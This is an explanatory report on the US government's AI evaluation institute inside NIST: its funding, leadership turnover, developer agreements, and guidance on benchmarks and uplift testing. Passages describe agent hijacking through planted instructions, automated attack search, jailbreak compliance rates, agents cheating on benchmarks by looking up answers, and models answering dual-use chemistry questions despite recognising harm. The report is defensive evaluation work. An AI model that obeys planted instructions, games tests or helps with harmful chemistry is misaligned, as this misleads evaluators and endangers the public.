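# Keeping the US AI Standards and Evaluation Institute within NIST and Linked to Institutes Abroad

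## What is the US institute, and what does it mean to house it in NIST and link it to others?

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is a small US government body that tests advanced AI models and writes guidance on how to test them. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency within the Department of Commerce. CAISSI and nine counterparts abroad form the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) coordinates. CAISSI has had three names since 2023, so "the US institute" is the simplest term that covers all three.

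One commerce secretary set up the institute without an act of Congress, and another later reshaped it. By the autumn of 2026, the White House was reportedly moving the institute's senior staff toward the president's offices. Whether the institute stays in NIST and keeps working with its counterparts abroad depends on several arrangements, each of which can fail without the others.

### A laboratory with no power to regulate

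Congress founded NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, and it took its present name in 1988. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* describes it as the "lead national laboratory" for the measurements and calibrations that underpin American commerce. Much of its work consists of keeping the country's reference standards of measurement, calibrating instruments, and selling reference materials, which are samples of certified composition that a chemistry laboratory can use to check its equipment. NIST had about 3,400 staff and a budget of just over $1.6 billion in early 2024, according to VentureBeat's *Biden appoints AI Safety Institute leaders as NIST funding concerns linger*.

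NIST also brings companies, agencies and standards bodies together to agree on technical practice. The U.S. Code's *Establishment, functions, and activities* (2024) authorizes it to assist industry, develop test methods, advise, and cooperate with other governments on voluntary standards, among other things. An AI section that Congress added to the U.S. Code's *Title 15* in 2021 lets NIST research how to measure AI systems, build datasets and test environments, and publish a voluntary framework for managing risk, though the framework may not require anyone to use particular products. Neither provision lets NIST license a model, order a developer to submit one, or fine anyone.

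ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, compares this with road safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the data and then prescribes national standards. NIST can test the AI models it can get access to and publish the results, but it cannot prescribe standards. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick describing the policy in May 2025: "we're not going to regulate it."

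Voluntary guidance can still gain legal weight through state law. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* describes state statutes that point developers toward NIST's risk framework, which NIST itself has no power to enforce.

The institute's lack of enforcement powers has an advantage. A company that shows a regulator a flaw may be supplying evidence against itself, so it is easier to bring bad news to a laboratory that can't enforce rules. Congress went further for one NIST program, on cyber risks to critical infrastructure, and barred federal, state and local agencies from using information that companies share through the program to regulate those companies. That law doesn't cover other NIST programs, so a developer that submits an AI model for testing has to rely on whatever protection its own agreement with the institute provides.

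### What the institute is for

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction (Mitchell, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). In June 2025 Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with an emphasis on innovation. It became CAISSI in the autumn of 2026, after President Trump signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026).

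The institute's latest change of name did not change its tasks. The Commerce Department's 2025 *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* set out six tasks for CAISI, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page repeats them nearly word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The institute is to be industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial models. It signs voluntary agreements with developers, who let it test their models though no law requires them to, and it leads unclassified tests of capabilities that could threaten national security, focusing on risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It compares American models with those of adversaries and looks for back doors in the adversaries' models. It works with the rest of NIST on guidelines, and with the defense, energy, homeland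 security and intelligence agencies on test methods.

Unlike the first five tasks, the sixth is to represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. Foreign institutes are therefore dealing with a scientific partner that is also instructed to argue for US industry.

NIST has other AI groups besides CAISI. In a March briefing for its advisory committee, NIST (2026) described CAISI alongside the Information Technology Laboratory, which studies how to measure the trustworthiness of AI systems and works on technical standards. CAISI specializes in the most capable models, American and foreign, and what people could do with them.

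### Measurement, evaluation, guideline, standard

People use these words loosely, and the differences matter for what an institute can do alone and what it can share. Take the question whether a model helps people carry out a cyberattack. Suppose 80 volunteers with modest computing skills each get a day to break into a practice network. Forty of them may use the model and forty may use only a search engine. This planned test is an evaluation. (Other evaluations examine how a model behaves when left to itself, or how well its safeguards hold against someone trying to get around them.)

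Now suppose 22 of the 40 people with the model get in, against 12 of the 40 without it. The measurement is the difference between 55% and 30%, together with a statement of how far chance could have moved it. With the usual 95% interval that comes to

$$0.55 - 0.30 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{40} + \frac{0.30 \times 0.70}{40}} \approx 0.25 \pm 0.21$$

so the true gain could lie anywhere between about 4 and 46 percentage points. The figures are invented, but the width of the interval is simply what groups of 40 give. A second institute that ran the same test and found a gain of 10 points would not have contradicted the first, although a newspaper might well report it that way.

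A guideline is advice on how to do such a test properly, including whom to recruit, how much time to allow, and what to report. The test in this example measures uplift, which is how far a model helps a person do a task. In November 2026 the institute published a draft of a voluntary guideline on evaluating uplift. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened the draft to public comment until February 22, 2027.

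A standard has wider agreement behind it, because companies, governments and specialists negotiate its text through a standards organization. A buyer in one country can then ask for a test by its standard number and know what a seller in another country did. NIST contributes through "zero drafts", early texts that it plans to develop with interested parties and then submit to standards organizations. By March 2026, it had published outlines for two, one on testing and one on documenting datasets and models. A finished standard is voluntary until a law or a contract requires it. In NIST's older work, "standard" can also mean a physical reference, such as a mass that laboratories use to check their scales, but in AI it nearly always means a document.

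### Housed

Housing the institute in NIST involves deciding who appoints its head, whose budget line funds it, whose legal powers it uses and who clears its publications. Bodies other than NIST could fill some of these roles.

The director of NIST needs Senate confirmation, and NIST (2026) announced in July 2026 that Arvind Raman had received it. No law requires this of the head of the institute, and the commerce secretary has had the choice of its leaders. NIST lists the first team as Secretary Gina Raimondo's picks. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Fall, the last permanent director, resigned in July 2026 after three months and that Raman became acting head. The vacancy has therefore, at least formally, tied the institute more closely to NIST, since one person now runs both.

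The institute's budget is small. A bipartisan group of senators asked in January 2024 for $10 million to help establish it within NIST, and ABC News still puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The $10 million is well under 1% of NIST's budget in early 2024. An agency as large as NIST can protect such a small item in a bad year, but it can also let the item shrink without many outsiders noticing.

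The institute has no statutory powers of its own, so it uses NIST's. It signs research agreements with companies under the authority Congress gave NIST to enter into contracts and cooperative research arrangements, and it works with foreign laboratories under NIST's authority to cooperate with other governments and scientific institutions. Formally, these powers belong to the secretary of commerce, acting through NIST's director. Any other host would need equivalent powers.

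The arrangement looks least like ordinary NIST work in how reports are cleared for publication. In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had directed CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the story. If that is right, people above NIST decided what CAISI could publish on the website NIST ran.

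The chain of command has since come into question too. In October, Reuters's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited the two men to co-manage the institute six months earlier. A few weeks later, ABC News gave a softer account, in which two former officials said staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. All of this comes from anonymous officials, and none of it legally removes the institute from NIST, but officials outside NIST may be directing its work.

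### Linked

A peer institute is a government or government-mandated body in another country that evaluates advanced AI. Links between such bodies vary considerably in strength. The weakest is a shared method, where institutes agree on how to run a test or report its result. The Network has published a list of key practices and open questions on these topics, which anyone can use. In a joint test, two or more institutes examine the same model and compare results. NIST's news listings include joint work by CAISI and UK AISI.

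Exchanging findings is more sensitive, because one institute may be giving another unpublished results about an unreleased model. Exchanging staff is probably the closest form of cooperation, because a scientist who spends six months in another laboratory learns things that no protocol records, such as which settings people changed halfway through and which results they privately distrust.

Some of these links would survive a dispute between governments better than others. Published methods would remain available, but either side could stop sharing unpublished findings at any time. NIST does have a mandate for this kind of work in its other fields, where Congress has charged it with keeping American measurement standards compatible with those of other nations.

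### Four kinds of continuity

The institute's survival involves four things that can continue or fail independently: its legal existence, its technical capacity, its freedom to report findings, and its relationships with developers and foreign partners. In 2026, these moved in different directions within a few months.

Legal existence means that the body exists, with tasks and someone entitled to carry them out. NIST exists by statute, and only Congress can abolish it. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* described the original institute as established "on a temporary basis", and in 2026 Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* noted that the institute's responsibilities are still not written into an act of Congress. A secretary who can re-establish the institute by announcement can presumably close it the same way. So far none has, and the institute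 has outlasted a change of president and two changes of name.

Technical capacity is the people, computers and test suites needed to produce useful results. It is hard to judge from outside, because an institute can keep its website and budget for some time after losing the staff who could run difficult tests. The US institute evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, in April 2026 and was still issuing guidance in November, which suggests some capacity, but ABC News also reports departures and the lack of a permanent leader.

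The June directive affected the institute's freedom to report, though less completely than some accounts suggest, including ABC News's statement in November that the institute had stopped publishing its research. NIST lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on June 16, a week after the Journal's story, and the draft on uplift followed in November. The missing reports are about how safely certain AI systems perform, and Congress began asking about them in August. Some senators had already told the administration that they valued the institute's public work. The *CAISI Letter* (2026), from Senator Budd's office, praises the institute for showing "in a public fashion" how leading Chinese models compare with American ones.

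In May 2026 the institute announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and said it had renegotiated its earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). This gave it access to more companies' unreleased models about a month before officials reportedly told it to stop reporting on models in public. Developers can accept more testing with less public reporting, and some may prefer it, since they get their own results in confidence either way. Peer institutes abroad are worse off because they see only what the US institute publishes, unless it shares its findings with them privately.

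## How does the institute test models and write guidance from inside NIST?

The institute can test AI models that are free to download without asking anyone. But most leading American models run only on their developers' servers, under terms of service that usually forbid users to attack them, and outsiders can't access a model before its release unless the developer agrees. The institute therefore normally starts an evaluation of an American model by making a voluntary agreement with its developer.

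### Getting access to a model

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI now have them too. NIST usually signs a memorandum of understanding with these developers, which records what each side intends to do but normally cannot be enforced in court. The developer gives the institute access to models before and after release, as NIST told its advisory committee in March 2026, and waives its terms of service so that staff can try to break the models' safeguards. The institute shares its results with the developer in confidence.

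Developers often provide versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. With its safeguards in place, a model may refuse questions about nerve agents even if it could answer them in detail, so testers can't measure that ability. NIST says only that the agreements allow testing in classified environments, but Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that the tests will take place there.

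NIST's summaries mention no requirement to submit every new model, allow a minimum time for testing or delay a release after a bad result. A developer that lost interest could presumably stop sending models. By continuing, it gets a confidential assessment of its model by government specialists in weapons and state-sponsored hacking, whom a private company would struggle to hire.

The institute uses other kinds of agreements with organizations that supply tests instead of models. A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) covers a joint project between a federal laboratory and an outside partner, while a data transfer agreement covers only the exchange of data. CAISI's partners under these agreements include METR and SecureBio, two nonprofits that test AI models, the research organization RAND, and Carnegie Mellon University. They give CAISI private benchmarks (test tasks that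 developers have not seen) and company data on how AI use is spreading, and CAISI can give them improved versions of the benchmarks.

### Choosing tests and getting the most out of the model

CAISI chooses its tests to fit the question being asked. It measures a model's overall ability with automated tests of software engineering, mathematics and general reasoning. For cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, it works with agencies that know those fields. It also examines new Chinese models soon after they appear and tests how well agents resist attack. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as email or a web browser.

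NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes hijacking, the main attack on agents. An attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email, and the agent follows them instead of the user's. To measure this, CAISI built an imitation of Google's office software and had language models fill it with thousands of realistic files. A tester gives the agent an ordinary office task, hides the attacker's instructions among the files, and counts how often the agent carries them out.

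That count depends heavily on the quality of the attacks. In the institute's first experiments, which it described in January 2025, the strongest attack from an existing public test succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest new attack tailored to the same model succeeded 81% of the time. Evaluators do similar work, called capability elicitation, when they measure what a model can do. They adjust prompts, tools and settings until a test shows the model's real ability. If evaluators don't try hard enough, a dangerous model can look harmless or a vulnerable one secure.

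CAISI has since automated the search for attacks. Its software starts with a set of attacks, keeps those that work best, alters them and tries again. CAISI can then estimate how much effort it takes to break each model, which is more useful than a pass or fail against a fixed list of attacks.

Scores can also come out too high, for example when an agent with internet access looks up the answers to a public test instead of working them out. CAISI has published research on this and other ways agents cheat. Someone therefore has to read at least some of the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the agent did.

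### Who sees the results

The developer sees the findings first and can use them to repair safeguards before release. The institute also passes findings to other agencies through a task force it chairs, called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). In March 2026 its members were the Departments of Homeland Security, Energy and War, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. Their specialists sometimes take part in the tests, so a biologist from another agency can comment on an experiment before it ends.

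By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that developers had not yet released. The public has seen few of them, and the June pause in reports described by the Wall Street Journal further limited what outsiders could learn. On August 3 the White House announced that it had finished a framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, noted that the announcement came weeks after rogue agents had breached companies. The White House released neither the document nor its metrics and gave no date for companies to start using the framework, according to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*.

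CAISI's public reports also focus on Chinese models and include American models, which most Americans use, mainly for comparison. America's AI Action Plan, a White House list of more than 90 recommended federal actions from July 2025, told NIST to study leading Chinese models for agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points and to publish the results "as appropriate". CAISI has no duty of confidentiality to Chinese developers and often doesn't need their permission to test their models.

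### The DeepSeek assessment

The clearest example is CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published in September 2025. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 public and private benchmarks. The gap in ability was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

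The models differed more on security. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow planted instructions as agents running on American frontier models. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique (a way of wording requests to get around safeguards), R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

The 94% and 8% figures come from a single known technique, which developers can train a model to resist. NIST later told its advisers that security benchmarks often overestimate how well models withstand attackers who adapt. The American models' true figure against a persistent attacker is therefore probably well above 8%. But CAISI ran its automated attack search on both countries' models and still found the Chinese ones much more vulnerable. The ranking looks reliable, though I would put little weight on the exact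 ratio.

CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. That count may well be right, but a foreign laboratory would find it much harder to check than the hijacking result. The laboratory could confirm from the test record whether an agent sent a password to an attacker, but counting misleading narratives depends on a judgment about which ones are misleading, and here one party to a political rivalry made that judgment.

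### What NIST AI 800-2 asks of an evaluator

The institute can test only a small share of the models in use, so it also writes advice for others who test them. On January 30, 2026, it released an initial draft of NIST AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmark evaluations. In these evaluations, a computer gives a model a fixed set of tasks and scores the answers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists the main readers as technical staff at AI developers, companies that deploy AI, and outside testing firms.

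Suppose a city wants a model to answer residents' questions about housing benefits. Under the draft, its staff would first write down what they want to measure and what decision the result will inform. They would then look for a benchmark and record whether it measures that ability directly or only stands in for it. A public test of legal reasoning would be a stand-in, since a model could pass it and still get the city's rules wrong. The draft also says that automated benchmarks suit tasks that are structured, checkable and stable over time. They are a poor way to judge whether a tenant would find an answer helpful.

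Next the staff would set the test conditions, including the wording of prompts, the tools available and the number of attempts at each question. Identical conditions make models easier to compare, but a prompt that suits one model may handicap another, and tuning the conditions to each model takes time and money. More reasoning effort can also raise a score, so a score means little without the cost of running the model. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, singles out internet access as especially consequential because it lets a model look up the answers. The staff would then debug the test, since a badly written answer key can mark correct answers wrong.

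The draft ends by calling for a measure of uncertainty beside every score, results on individual questions as well as the average, and claims no broader than the test supports. For example, the city could say that a model answered 85% of these 200 questions correctly under these conditions, but not that it "understands housing law". The draft also describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

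### How much does repeating a test help?

The draft separates two sources of uncertainty. A different set of questions might have been easier or harder, and a model may answer the same question differently on another try. If a test has $n$ questions, the model tries each one $k$ times, and $p_i$ is its chance of getting question $i$ right, then the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}{n}+\frac{\mathrm{E}\left[p_i(1-p_i)\right]}{nk}$$

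The left-hand term comes from the choice of questions, so more tries at each question don't shrink it. Suppose a model averages 60% on 200 questions, the variance of $p_i$ is 0.16, and the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$ is 0.08. One try at each question gives a 95% margin of error of about 6.8 percentage points. Five tries at each, or 1,000 answers in total, reduce the margin only to 5.8 points. Asking 1,000 different questions once each would produce the same number of answers and reduce it to 3.0 points.

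An evaluator who only wants a precise average should usually add more questions rather than more tries per question. The draft therefore treats the number of tries as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that this misses the main reason to repeat a test. Two agents may each succeed 70% of the time, but if one always fails on the same tasks, its owner can send those tasks to a person. The owner of the other can't do this if it fails on different tasks every time. A single run can't tell the two agents apart.

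The Princeton researchers tested 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five tries at each task. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability improved only slightly. Agents often coped with real technical failures but had trouble when someone reworded a request. The researchers wanted NIST to treat reliability as a separate goal and make repeated runs a basic requirement.

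They call these findings preliminary, and they used few benchmarks. They also found that mistakes in an answer key distort measures of reliability more than accuracy, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the key is wrong. Anyone who follows their advice will need cleaner tests as well as more runs. Even so, I think they are right about agents that act without supervision, because an average score is a poor guide to the damage a failure could do. For a quick comparison of chatbots, running every test five times may waste money.

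CAISI and NIST's Information Technology Laboratory took up the statistical side in a companion report, NIST AI 800-3. It recommends generalized linear mixed models, a family of statistical models that can separate a model's ability from the difficulty of each question. A simple member of the family is

$$\log\frac{p_{mi}}{1-p_{mi}}=a_m-d_i$$

where $p_{mi}$ is the chance that model $m$ answers question $i$ correctly, $a_m$ is the model's ability and $d_i$ is the question's difficulty, which the analyst treats as a random draw from a wider stock of possible questions. NIST applied the approach to 22 leading models on three common benchmarks and found that in many cases it gave a more precise estimate of uncertainty than current techniques. The estimates of difficulty are useful too, because a question that strong models miss and weak ones get right may simply have the wrong answer in the key.

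### From draft to final text

The 800-2 draft was open for comment for 60 days, until March 31, 2026. In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), civil rights groups praised the draft's attention to validity and reproducibility and suggested ways to expand it. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) pointed out that insurers, regulators and certification bodies increasingly rely on evaluation results. Many of those readers have no technical training, and the group wanted the guidance to account for them.

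After a comment period, NIST can revise a draft and publish a final version, or release it for another round of comments. The institute's earlier guidance on the misuse of powerful models, NIST AI 800-1, went to a second public draft in January 2025. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) explains that people could comment on 800-1 through a federal website with a public docket. CAISI took comments on 800-2 by email and did not plan to publish them, although the public may still be able to obtain them on request. This makes it hard for outsiders to see which objections changed the text. In July 2026, nearly four months after comments on 800-2 closed, the Network's guidance referred readers to it for advice on testing agents and still linked to the initial draft, so other institutes were already relying on a text that NIST could still change.

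The November draft on uplift, NIST SP 2400-801, is at an earlier stage and has a 90-day comment period. CAISI had said in January that it expected to write guidelines for other types of evaluation, and uplift is an obvious gap in 800-2. A benchmark has no human user, so it can show that a model knows the steps of a dangerous procedure, but not how much the model helps a beginner carry them out. Measuring that takes a trial with volunteers, which is slow and expensive. If the task is harmful, such as making a nerve agent, the evaluator also needs a safe substitute for the volunteers to attempt.

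### DualChem and the work with industry

DualChem, a benchmark from October 2026, shows why the distinction matters. Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data for AI, developed it with the institute under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) from February 2025. Its 600 questions cover chemistry, a subject the government chose. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level training checked them. Earlier tests concentrated on openly harmful requests, while these questions could come from an honest chemist or a dangerous one, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

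Scale ran about 30 leading models on it. On average, they answered roughly 50% of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. More worryingly, models often disagreed with experts about how serious a question's harmful uses were, and they answered in most cases even when they recognized a possible harmful use. Scale's researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

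Scale's research lead described DualChem as a study of how much uplift a novice can get. In the terms of 800-2, though, it measures only a proxy for uplift, because no novices took part. Someone who can't carry out the procedure may get no use from a correct answer, and even a partly wrong answer may save weeks. The results are better evidence of when models refuse.

Scale keeps the questions secret so that developers can't train their models on them, deliberately or by accident, but this also prevents outsiders from looking for bad questions. Scale also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells testing to governments and companies. The institute gained a test in a field where few people have the expertise to write one. It would be in a stronger position if someone independent of both partners could inspect a sample of the questions.

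The largest partnership is the NIST AI Consortium, which had more than 290 member organizations under a shared cooperative research and development agreement in March 2026. NIST founded it in 2024 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium. In 2026, NIST renamed it, broadened its goals to include innovation and adoption, set up six task groups on measurement and evaluation, and invited new members. The shared agreement saves NIST from negotiating with hundreds of organizations separately. It also brings in hospitals, universities and smaller firms that don't have unreleased models to submit for testing.

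CAISI launched a separate program for agents, the AI Agent Standards Initiative, on February 17, 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes its aim as making agents secure and able to work with one another's systems. Companies were already selling agents by then, but Schlenoff told a meeting of standards specialists that no consensus standards for them existed. CAISI also asked the public how to secure agents and received about 400 submissions. A testing laboratory could not settle such questions alone, because a standard for how agents identify themselves or ask for permission works only if competing companies adopt it.

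### What the rest of NIST does

The Information Technology Laboratory does more of the general work on AI measurement. Its ARIA program tests applications with people using them, and GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* explains that it combines the judgments of trained annotators with feedback from the human testers. NIST has also drafted a four-stage method for organizations that want to design their own evaluations, which was open for comment until October 6, 2026, according to NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.)

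The institute's security work fits fairly well with the rest of NIST's. NIST's cybersecurity staff released a draft in November 2026 that classifies attacks on AI systems and defines terms for them, with new material on agents, as NIST (2026) announced. The institute measures how often such attacks succeed. The division of work is less clear for incidents during training or testing. CAISSI has published practices for preparing for them. The cybersecurity program held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants in May and is considering its own resources for developers, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). Two sets of advice from one agency could easily confuse the companies meant to follow them.

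Much of this work relies on abilities NIST had before the institute existed. NIST has tested face recognition software from outside companies since 2000, and it has long experience with CRADAs, public comment and voluntary standards. The advice on uncertainty in 800-2 draws on a general NIST guide to measurement uncertainty. An older NIST planning document listed testing other organizations' AI systems among the agency's tasks.

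NIST is still starting traditional programs like these. In July 2026 it opened AI Technology Evaluation. Anyone who meets the technical requirements can submit a model, and NIST runs it on data the developer has not seen. *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST warned against reading too much into early results from so few datasets.

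The institute's own contribution is narrower and harder to replace. NIST's older programs had no standing arrangement to receive unreleased models with their safeguards removed, and no task force to share the results with the National Security Agency. They also had little need for people who spend weeks testing what a model can be pushed into doing. A new host could copy the comment procedure in a few months, but it would have to persuade each developer to trust it with an unreleased model and hire or keep the few people who know how to test one.

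## What does the institute's existence rest on, and what has survived since 2023?

Congress never passed an act founding the institute. It exists because one commerce secretary created it and later officials have left it in place. Transformer points out that neither AI companies nor other government offices have any legal duty to listen to the institute's findings.

### Borrowed powers and about $15 million

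The institute's work has a firmer legal basis than the institute itself. If a secretary closed the institute, NIST would keep its statutory powers and could lawfully run the same tests. But those powers don't require a secretary to keep a separate center, staff it properly or let it publish.

Because the institute relies on NIST's powers, its contracts have lasted longer than its name. Scale AI signed its research agreement with the US AI Safety Institute. Work under the agreement continued while the institute changed names twice and lost two directors, and by the time that work produced DualChem, FedScoop was calling the institute CAISSI.

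Congress appropriated $10 million for the institute for fiscal 2026, which ended on September 30, 2026. Transformer also counts a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects at federal agencies. The loan covers two years, so half of it brings the institute's funding for the year to about $15 million. A third of that money therefore comes from a loan that will run out. ABC News gives only the $10 million appropriation, which helps explain why the institute's funding looks worse against that of the much richer British institute in its comparison than in Transformer's.

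The appropriation is the closest thing the institute has to approval from Congress. It funds the institute for a year but doesn't require it to exist the year after. Congress could end that funding just by leaving it out of the next budget.

The number of staff is harder to establish. Transformer reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many people as the US institute, and that the American staff include some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. One of them is Paul Christiano, the institute's head of AI safety, who once led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. If each employee costs $250,000 a year in salary, benefits and overheads, which is a guess, the whole appropriation would pay for about 40 people and no computing. In a group that small, losing two or three specialists could end a line of work.

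Officials who differ on many other issues think the institute's budget is too small. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told lawmakers the institute would benefit from more resources. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who sponsors a bill to write the institute into law, thought it probably needed close to $100 million a year.

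### An order revoked and a name changed

On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order on AI that President Biden had signed in October 2023. That order had given NIST a list of AI tasks and required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. The institute lost its presidential backing but continued to exist, because the Commerce Department had created it and did not close it. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI also survived, since they were voluntary and did not depend on the order, and it reached an agreement with Scale AI in February.

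The institute's technical capacity was less secure. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, left in February 2025. NIST's list of the institute's news includes no research or guidance between January 2025 and the White House's AI Action Plan in July. An outsider can't tell whether the staff had stopped producing work or were waiting to learn what the new administration would let them publish.

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become CAISI. He explained the change by saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. But the institute had never had the power to limit anyone. Under the announcement, CAISI and its testing stayed inside NIST, and CAISI was to work regularly with other Commerce bureaus, including the Bureau of Industry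 and Security, which administers export controls.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the announcement. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes the group's president, Brad Carson, calling it a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carson wanted such a body to exist, so he had reason to stress continuity, but he turned out to be right about the technical work. CAISI published its 19-benchmark assessment of DeepSeek that September. According to NIST's list, in the following months it issued guidance on testing and a report on monitoring AI systems already in use (NIST AI 800-4), and agreed to help the General Services Administration evaluate models that federal agencies buy. Carson added that lawmakers still had to give the institute enough resources and authority, which they had not done more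 than a year later.

The larger change was in what the institute reported to the public. In late 2024 it had published the results of a joint pre-release test with UK AISI of an American model. Since the renaming, every evaluation on NIST's list that focuses on one developer's models has been of a Chinese developer's. The institute's public reporting on American models had therefore narrowed well before June 2026, when officials reportedly told it to stop.

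Despite Lutnick's instruction to resist foreign regulation, the institute also stayed in the Network and contributed to the joint list of practices that the Network published after changing its own name.

### Two directors gone in three months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the institute. He was out within days, and accounts differ on whether he had started. Transformer reports that the White House removed him four days into the job. A Commerce official told The Daily Signal that the department had decided to go in a different direction, and the outlet reported that the department had selected Chris Fall while Burns was still in the hiring process.

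The official explanation doesn't cover what was wrong with the first direction. MeriTalk relays a fuller Washington Post account that the White House had Burns removed after realizing he used to work for Anthropic, a company the administration had clashed with. Transformer also attributes the decision partly to hostility toward Anthropic. No official has confirmed this on the record in either account.

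If the Post is right, the episode matters beyond this one appointment. Few people know how to test the most capable models, and most of them learned at a handful of companies. An administration that rules out candidates because of a former employer has even fewer people to choose from, and candidates from other companies may wonder whether theirs will be the next to fall out of favor.

Fall came from government science, not from that field. According to MeriTalk, he directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration, held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research, worked at the White House science office, and then spent nearly four years as a vice president at MITRE, a research nonprofit. He could presumably deal with the security agencies more easily than a machine learning researcher could. He resigned on July 20, three months after his appointment.

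The government gave no reason for his departure, and a spokesperson for Trump declined to comment, according to Quartz (2026). A Commerce official told the news site Axios that the appointment had always been temporary and that NIST's new director, Arvind Raman, had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) notes that Raman had taken office only on June 30. The appointment may always have been temporary, but that fits poorly with the department's statement in April. The statement, quoted by The Daily Signal, called Fall "the next Director" and praised his scientific leadership, which people don't usually do when introducing a temporary appointee.

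In July the department expected to name a successor within weeks. In November ABC News reported that the institute still had no permanent head.

Testing continued through the leadership changes. CAISI evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in the month of the Burns affair, signed new agreements with developers under Fall, and published a joint test with UK AISI three days after he resigned. The changes did not end the institute's legal existence or its relationships, but the damage to its technical capacity is probably slower and harder to see. Without a director, evaluators can finish the tests they have planned, but they have more trouble recruiting, asking for money or deciding which work to drop.

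### The agreements page disappears

On May 5, 2026, NIST announced the testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Later that month the Commerce Department removed the details from its website without explanation. The three companies did not answer questions from Reuters, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*.

The Next Web interpreted the deletion as a sign of disagreement inside the government. Several federal officials had publicly questioned whether the government should have models before their release, because foreign spies might try to steal them. That worry is reasonable, since an office that holds unreleased models with weakened safeguards is an attractive target. But security is a poor explanation for the deletion, because removing a web page after the news has spread worldwide does nothing to protect the models.

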